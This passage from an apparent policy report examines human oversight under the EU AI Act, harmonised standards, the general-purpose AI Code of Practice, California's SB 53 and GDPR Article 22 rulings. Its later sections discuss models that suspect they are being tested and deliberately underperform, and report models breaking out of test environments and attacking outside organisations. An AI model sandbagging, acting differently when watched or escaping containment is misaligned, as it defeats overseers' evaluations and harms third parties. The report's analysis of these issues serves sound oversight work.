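| disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | a button that moves applicant 1,400 onto the shortlist | a rule that managers do not penalise recruiters for using it |
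| intervene in the system or stop it safely | a control that halts automatic rejections and keeps every file | authority to use the control, and a plan for hiring by hand |

The entry on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. A recruiter could know all about automation bias and still accept every score without contradicting that wording. Like the OECD's "capacity", the list covers what people are able to do and does not require anyone to override anything.

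Article 14 also doesn't settle whether somebody must read application 1,400. The retailer could argue that "commensurate" permits it to check a sample, since reading everything would remove most of the reason for buying the tool. An applicant could answer that oversight isn't effective if nobody looks at the rejection. Checking a sample of low-ranked files and letting applicants ask for a review seems a defensible compromise, but the text doesn't specifically require it.

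Paragraph 5 contains the article's only numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, the recognition of people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. If a football club's cameras match a face in the crowd to a list of banned supporters, the club may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses one false match in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 25. The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same misleading confidence score.

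EU or national law can waive this two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Speed and staffing may justify a waiver in some cases, but a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, which is more serious than a football supporter missing a game.

### What the employer must arrange

Article 26 requires the retailer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The retailer would not meet this requirement by assigning a junior recruiter who understands the tool but lacks the authority to change a ranking without a director's permission, or a director who has that authority but lacks training and has never seen the tool's error rates.

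The list does not include time. A recruiter who has one eight-hour day to review 2,000 applications can spend about 14 seconds on each. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, but the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an employer under pressure will cite that freedom.

The retailer also has to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the software firm's manual requires recruiters to check 100 low-ranked applications in every round, the retailer must do it, but it has more freedom if the manual doesn't cover such checks. The provider therefore partly decides how much oversight work its customers must do, and it has a commercial reason to keep that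 work light.

The 2026 amendment softened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and they now have to take measures to support its development. That change concerns staff in general, so the retailer's overseers still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

### How standards turn open words into checks

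A harmonised standard should replace phrases such as "effectively overseen" with requirements a tester can check. For example, it might require that recruiters can open any applicant's file from the ranking, and that a tester plant 20 wrong scores and record how many the recruiters correct. Under Article 40, an AI system that meets a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, as is already the case for medical devices. Standards are voluntary for both, but for some biometric systems, using them can spare the provider an assessment by an outside body.

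In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it will judge the AI standards. Under its checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. The last criterion makes sense for machinery, but it limits what a standard on human oversight can cover. If a retailer uses an AI system for hiring, the standard can specify the recruiter's screen, but the recruiter's working hours depend on the retailer. The Commission's list of the articles that the standards must support does not include Article 26, which sets out the obligations of organisations that use high-risk systems.

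The Commission first asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023, with delivery due in 2025. They missed that deadline. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to cover quality management, but decided against it because that standard uses a different concept of risk and its management system has a different objective.

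In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed their committee to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation had a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. When the committee skips the vote, it leaves comments from the consultation until the next version, so the first standards may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

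As of early December 2026, the standards most relevant to the hiring tool have reached different stages:

- **Quality management (EN 18286).** CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.
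- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** The committee sent a draft out for consultation in May. The German standards body still lists it as a draft in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, with a German and English version dated October.
- **Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1).** This is also still in development. The draft on risk management relies on it and cites it without a year.

A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its own work. The software firm can now gain a presumption that its procedures are adequate, but not that a recruiter can effectively oversee its product.

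CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One software firm could accept a two-point gap between the rates at which its tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, while a competitor accepted eight points, and both could be following the prescribed process. There is a good reason not to specify levels, since a single standard has to cover exam grading, credit scoring and border control, and no threshold would suit them all. But letting providers choose is in tension with the Commission's wish for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices.

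### Private bodies and questions of rights

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and critics object that they are deciding matters that belong to legislators and courts. An engineer can measure a gap between men and women in a ranking, but deciding how large a gap society should tolerate is a question about equality. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not see its minutes or find out whom its members worked for.

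The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the point about rights seriously. In the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the two organisations would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. She also cited EU Court of Justice rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

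The Commission replied that it checks every standard before citing it, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not take part in the drafting. The Commission defended industry's central role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users. It also pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

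That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check how well the figure counters the complaint. The committee's structure is better evidence of participation, since a small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management and the European trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

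The Commission argued against disclosing the minutes. It said that drafts and meeting papers are not EU law, since a standard has legal effects only once the Commission cites it, and that disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of working papers.

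European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record for the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nonetheless asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed, though she has no power to compel it.

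The draft on risk management partly avoids the objection, because the committee has declined to set acceptable levels of risk. But the draft leaves that decision to the provider, whose deliberations are even less public than the committee's.

### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, the final form of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Parliament and Council said that the standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires, and that these delays made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

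The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, so the X-ray company has eight months longer than the software firm. The duties will start on these dates even if the committee is still working on the oversight standard.

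Companies had a fair case for delay, since they would otherwise have had to redesign products twice, first on their own reading of the Act and again when the standards appeared. But the delay hurts the people the duties should protect. Job applicants ranked by a hiring tool will wait 16 months longer for a legal requirement of effective oversight, although much of Article 14 is clear enough to follow without a standard, including the need for recruiters to be able to overrule a score.

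The postponement also weakens the argument that private standards are merely voluntary aids. Lawmakers delayed binding duties partly because those aids were not ready.

### Guidance in the meantime

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), may be the most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far. The guide drew on a pilot with companies. It is not binding, and the agency plans to revise it as standards and EU guidelines appear.

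For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop who reverses actions afterwards, because damage to someone's rights may be hard to undo. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much public aid a family should receive, and an official examines each case and sets the final amount.

Under that approach, the retailer's recruiters would validate 1,900 rejections as well as 100 places on the shortlist. This is stricter than anything in Article 14, but a recruiter could easily comply with only cursory checks, confirming all 2,000 outcomes in a day at 14 seconds each.

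Two other AESIA recommendations would help expose such rubber-stamping. The first is that the system record both its proposal and the person's decision. If the retailer's log shows that recruiters changed none of 2,000 outcomes, either the tool is very accurate or the recruiters aren't checking it. The second is a "forced error" mode, which would let the deployer run much the same test on its staff that the X-ray company skipped. This mode is optional and AESIA sets no pass mark, but a public authority's recommendation will make it harder for a provider to argue that such testing is outside accepted practice.

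AESIA lets the deployer choose between the two forms of oversight, and the provider has to supply the technical means for either. The retailer would therefore have to document and justify its choice, whichever form the software firm assumed in its manual.

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue guidelines explaining, with practical examples, which systems are high-risk. Such examples can confirm that a CV-ranking tool is high-risk, but they cannot establish how many files a recruiter must open. Article 96 separately provides for guidelines on applying the requirements, and the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the late standards. At that point it had no plans to write binding "common specifications", though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

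### Human review instead of a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required professional users of AI to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a local news site publishes 40 AI-written reports of council meetings a day. It must label them as AI-generated unless an editor checks each one against the minutes and the publisher accepts editorial responsibility. Article 50 sets no minimum depth of review and does not require the editor to have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires of overseers. If the editor spends only 30 seconds on each report, the publisher could argue that this is still a review. A regulator could answer that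 the exemption makes sense only if someone could have caught a mistake.

Editorial responsibility makes the exemption less generous than it first appears, because readers and courts can hold someone to account for a false report. It also gives the publisher a reason to check carefully, at least where an error could lead to a libel claim. That incentive is weak when a lawsuit is unlikely, and the publisher may then spend only 30 seconds checking the report.

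## The most advanced models: the EU code of practice and surveys of company practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that power chatbots and AI agents and that other companies build into their products. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Such a model has no single intended purpose, so its provider can't fit safeguards to one use, as the maker of a CV-ranking tool can. The provider must look for and reduce dangers that could affect a whole society, such as help with building biological weapons.

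Suppose a company is about to release a model with extensive knowledge of viruses. It tests how dangerous the model is with a 300-question multiple-choice quiz, as its five main competitors do. A more demanding method is the human uplift study, in which researchers give one group of volunteers the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well the two groups plan a laboratory task. Such a study would cost the company €800,000 and delay the release by three months. Can the company rely on the quiz?

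### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

"Standardised" and "state of the art" are hard to satisfy together, because a method usually becomes standard only once it is no longer new. A method can be both if "standardised" means written down precisely enough for someone else to repeat. Researchers can describe an uplift study that precisely long before a standards body adopts it.

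Article 55 doesn't list acceptable protocols, so independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only its safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

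Signatories write a framework describing how they manage systemic risk. Before they put a model on the market, they identify its risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They explain their reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### A standard beyond what competitors do

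The Code's glossary distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The glossary also defines "appropriate", which covers anything suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether it is best practice, the state of the art or something newer. How much a company must do therefore depends on which term a measure contains.

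| What the company must do | Term in the Code | Is it enough to copy competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its overall framework up to date (Measure 1.3) | At least state-of-the-art | No |
| Evaluate the model (Measure 3.2) | At least state-of-the-art | No |
| Model how harm could come about (Measure 3.3) | At least state-of-the-art | No |
| Monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5) | Appropriate | Possibly |
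| Build in safeguards, such as filters and refusals (Measure 5.1) | Appropriate | Possibly, if the risk is then acceptable |

The company with the virus quiz can't defend it by pointing out that its five competitors use it too. Their choice suggests at most that the quiz is best practice, and even that is uncertain, since they may use it because it is cheap. Measure 3.2 lists both question sets and uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods, without ranking them. The company would have to show that its quiz is at the forefront for this particular danger.

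For high-risk systems such as the retailer's hiring tool, Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. This is a lower standard than the Code's, so a software firm that copies careful competitors has a reasonable defence. Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", which gives the Code's stricter definition some support in the Act itself. But companies accept that definition voluntarily, and a court applying Article 55 to a company that has not signed the Code could choose a less strict one.

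The table also shows that the code applies "state of the art" mostly to risk assessment, while the safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate". This makes some sense, because a company that measures a risk badly can't know which safeguards it needs. Recital (a) reduces the difference by recognising that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

The state of the art also changes. Under Measure 1.3, signatories reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework no longer works. These grounds can include a serious incident or near miss involving a competitor's similar model.

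If all six companies adopted uplift studies and agreed that nothing worked better, the studies would become best practice. Under a literal reading of the glossary, they would then no longer qualify as state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, even if nobody had a better method.

### When a weaker method is enough, and when the best one isn't

Under recital (a), a signatory may use a method less advanced than the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. On a 300-question quiz with four options per question, pure guessing would produce about 75 correct answers. If the model gets 78 after testers have tried hard to draw out its knowledge, the company could argue that an uplift study would add nothing. If the model gets 270, it clearly has the knowledge, but the quiz can't show whether a novice could do anything dangerous with that knowledge, so the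 company would need the uplift study.

Under the Code's proportionality recital, the depth of an assessment and the detail of its documentation should match the systemic risk, and a company needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The OECD's guidance for companies differs in that its expectations also depend on a company's size and resources. The Code does simplify procedures for small companies, but the depth of their assessments should still match the risk their models pose.

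Measure 4.2 settles what a company should do when even the best method leaves a serious danger unresolved, which the OECD's clause does not. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so running the best available test isn't enough by itself. They must also include a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and safeguards.

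Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, which is the weak point. The Code doesn't set the levels of risk, but it limits companies' freedom by requiring measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and a justification that the AI Office can read.

The Code requires people at the company to decide whether to release a model and to record how they decided. It does not require anyone to check the model's individual answers, so human control here differs from the oversight of a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that providers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It draws on best practice from other safety-critical industries, which is a useful check on a young industry because the glossary's definition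 of best practice depends on what AI companies accept.

### Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

Sources disagree about what a company gains by following the Code. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), compliance gives a presumption of conformity, the benefit that EU law attaches to harmonised standards.

The Act's text does not support this. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but only the harmonised standard gives them the presumption. The Code's objectives also recognise that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but that phrase alone would not settle the question as Article 55(2) does, because an authority can rebut a presumption too.

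A presumption of compliance would make little difference in everyday supervision. The European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Providers that haven't signed have to show by other adequate means that they comply. In a dispute, a presumption would require the AI Office to explain why a company that followed the Code had still broken the law, whereas without one the company has to persuade the AI Office that it did enough.

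### Who determines the forefront?

Neither the Act nor the Code contains a procedure for deciding which methods are at the forefront. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one. They argue that the state of the art should emerge from scientific scrutiny by a wide group of experts, including academics and civil society, and not from what providers do. On their account, best practice depends on acceptance by providers, and the state of the art goes "beyond" it because outsiders have tested the claim that a method is at the forefront. This also removes the glossary's odd result, because a method that all six companies use can remain state of the art if independent experts have examined it and found nothing better.

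The memo has three criteria. A measure must be available, meaning that providers can technically carry it out. It must also be proportionate. The Future Society, the think tank that helped produce the memo, describes this as lying at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Finally, it must be verifiable, so that people outside the company can examine the evidence. The availability criterion puts the proposal near the middle level of the German *Kalkar* decision, because a precaution that nobody can yet carry out would not count.

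An uplift study shows how the criteria work. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on tasks related to making a biological threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

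The method is available, since a company has used it. Verifiability is harder to establish. Outsiders can check the group sizes and the statistics, but publishing the full tasks and model answers might help someone build a weapon. The memo would allow partial disclosure in such cases.

Proportionality is the least decisive criterion. A method is on the "optimal frontier" if no other gives as much information for less effort. The quiz gives a little information for little effort, and the uplift study gives more for much more effort, so both may be on the frontier. The memo uses the precautionary principle to choose between them, because uncertain or elevated risks justify stricter measures even if they take more effort. A model that answers 270 of 300 questions about viruses correctly would pose such a risk, so the company should run the uplift study.

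The three-month delay is probably a greater burden on the company than the study's €800,000 cost, because a competitor could release its model first. The company might still object to the cost, but that is a weak excuse for a business worth billions. An objection to the study has less force if every competitor has to run the same one. It still has some force if the study is too small to detect a real effect, because the company would then have paid for false reassurance.

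Secrecy is a more difficult problem. The more a company withholds, the less anyone can verify, and a company might call a test dangerous to publish in order to hide embarrassing results. A provider that invents a better test may also keep it secret to avoid raising its own obligations, or announce it to raise its rivals' costs.

The memo's answer is a three-step process:

1. Experts and officials monitor where current methods fall short, for example because a new kind of risk has appeared.
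2. Anyone, including a university or a competitor, develops a better method and sends the evidence to the AI Office, through a secure channel if necessary.
3. The AI Office judges whether the method meets the criteria, with help from scientists on contested claims, and announces the result.

The AI Office would list accepted methods in a register and restrict access to sensitive details. The company could then check whether an uplift study was state of the art for its model, which knows a lot about viruses. But the register would need constant updating, and an outdated one might give companies an official excuse to use old methods.

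It also needs competent judges. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. The office can also draw on the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. At least three members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote the memo. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and members must declare their interests, but people who wrote a demanding standard may be less sceptical of it than others would be. Without an outside procedure, though, each company would probably decide for itself whether its methods are at the forefront, which would be worse.

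In some areas there may be little to register yet. Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, which means tracing the paths by which a model could cause harm. As late as September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop about the technical foundations of risk modelling.

### What company documents can prove

Most public evidence about company practice comes from documents the companies wrote themselves. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched safety frameworks, model reports and similar material from more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the Code's measures. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

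This result counters the complaint that the Code's drafters invented duties no company could meet. It doesn't show that the practices are common, since five out of a dozen or more is a minority. It also doesn't show how well companies carry them out. Two companies may both write that they test for biological risks when one ran a quiz in an afternoon and the other spent three months on an uplift study. The authors did not treat their mapping as a test of legal compliance.

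The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that evidence on whether risk management works in the real world "remains limited".

A company's documents are good evidence of what it has promised and which methods it knew about. They can also reveal that the company hasn't kept a promise, if its framework promises a test and the model report contains no results. They can't prove that staff ran a test carefully or acted on a bad result. Omissions also prove little, because companies keep some security measures secret for good reasons.

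The AI Office can see more than these researchers could. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model behaved dangerously in 1% of test runs, five random samples would miss it about 95% of the time. Signatories must also hand over any runs that matter to understanding the risk, but they first decide which ones matter. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should for serious risks.

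### When a model suspects a test

Even a careful, fully documented evaluation can give misleading results if the model treats the task as a likely test and behaves differently as a result. Advanced models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it may be a test.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 test runs, only the other four can reveal the problem, and there is about a 66% chance that none of them will. To have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, testers would need 29 runs in which the model does not suspect a test. At this rate of suspicion, that would take about 725 runs in total.

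The real position may be better, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. It may also be worse, if the few runs in which the model didn't suspect a test are unlike ordinary use. Testers can't easily tell which from the results alone.

The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. A model might therefore know more than its reassuring score of 78 on the virus quiz suggests. The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how its test environment differs from real use, and it can monitor the model after release. But if no known method makes tests realistic enough, a company can use the state of the art and still learn little. To call the risk acceptable,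 it would then need a large safety margin or other safeguards that work even if the model behaves badly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and keeps these powers for cases where those are not enough.

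The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

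The first hard cases are tests that went wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the Code, so signing it is little guarantee against such incidents. The incidents don't prove that the companies' safeguards fell below the state of the art, just as a data breach doesn't by itself prove inadequate security under the GDPR.

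Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes Euronews reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

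The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December, although some news reports call this an investigation. Its spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report quoting people who said proceedings could start in December or January. Nobody has yet received a fine under these rules, and the AI Office has not ruled publicly on whether a particular method is state of the art.

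The first dispute may be over whether the Act covers these tests at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The companies can argue that this exclusion still applies when a test goes wrong, which would leave the risks created by the tests outside the EU's strictest standard for testing dangerous models. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development, and that an exemption for laboratory work makes little sense once a model is attacking outside organisations. Signatories of the code have also accepted in recital (a) that they should manage risks during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the reach of the Act.

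### California's approach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), instead requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry it out, but the law doesn't require them to reach the state of the art.

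The company with the virus quiz could therefore publish that it relies on the quiz because its competitors do. Critics could call this inadequate, and customers or investors might react, but the explanation would not in itself break California's law. The company would break the law if it promised an uplift study and then skipped it. California's approach avoids having to decide where the forefront lies, but it lets the industry set its own standard, whether the industry is cautious or careless. California's penalties are also much lower, at up to $1 million per violation, whereas a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU.

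California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that developers use internally. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement applies even if the model is not yet on the market.

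## Court rulings and regulators' guidance on when a human decision counts

Data protection law has the longest record of judging whether a person made a decision or only passed on a machine's. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company avoids the restriction if it can show that a person decided, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as proof.

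Suppose the retailer with 2,000 applicants now has one recruiter review them all. For each applicant, the screen shows a score, a recommendation to invite or reject, and a link to the CV. The recruiter spends ten seconds on each, finishes in about five and a half hours, and follows the recommendation in all but 16 cases. Does clicking on each outcome mean that the recruiter decided it?

### Article 22 and the 2018 guidance

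Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

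Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person was involved before it was made. Human intervention after an automated refusal is a safeguard for the person refused. Offering appeals provides that safeguard, but it doesn't show that a person made the original decision.

Europe's data protection regulators explained when a decision is "solely" automated in joint guidelines, which they revised in February 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed. A decision is still solely automated if employees routinely apply a system's output without actually influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators set no minimum time for a review and did not explain how to measure a reviewer's influence.

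### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a person with a poor score, identified in court papers as OQ. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

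In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the lender's independent decision, according to National Law Review. The CJEU rejected this argument and held that a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) says the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders refusing applicants with poor scores in almost every case.

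The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which couldn't explain it, and not on the agency, which understood it. The ruling therefore places that duty on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

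Before this judgment, a company could defend itself by arguing that a person made the final decision. A court now also has to ask how much that person relied on the score. But the CJEU took heavy reliance as given in this case, so it didn't have to say how much reliance counts as heavy or how to measure it.

The Hamburg data protection regulator applied the court's reasoning to AI on the day of the judgment. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports the regulator's view that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that people then take. Software that ranks job applicants is an example.

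Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a system that sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work. A lower court had cleared the system because advisers at the public employment service made the final decision. The higher court sent the case back because the lower court also had to establish how far the calculated result determined what the advisers did.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim. The case concerned explanations,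 not human review, but it is relevant to both because a recruiter who doesn't know why an applicant scored 40 can't judge whether the score is wrong.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

In the Dutch cases about Uber, the company had closed the accounts of drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal for alleged fraud. The drivers demanded an explanation of the decisions, which they said were automated. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had made them, and in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim.

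The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. Both courts had much the same description of the review team, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what its members could do and had done. The ruling adds to SCHUFA by indicating that a company claiming human involvement should expect to have to prove it.

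On the same day, the court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's systems deducted money from drivers' earnings and used fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate work. The court treated these as automated decisions that Ola had to explain. Article 22 can therefore cover a series of small decisions about pay and work, as well as a decision to dismiss someone.

The dispute with Uber's French drivers led to a much larger fine of €824,990,000, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) announced on 21 August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The AP also found that Uber had not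 told drivers enough about these decisions.

CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with the AP. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations and explains that temporary suspensions counted as significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides. In 2021, the district court had considered a temporary block too minor to fall under Article 22.

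The fine offers less guidance on the ten-second recruiter than its size suggests, because if no person took part at all, the AP didn't have to decide how much involvement is enough. The case does show when review should happen, since the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions "first", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Uber's current practice can't settle what happened before 2023, although it might affect the size of the fine.

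### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

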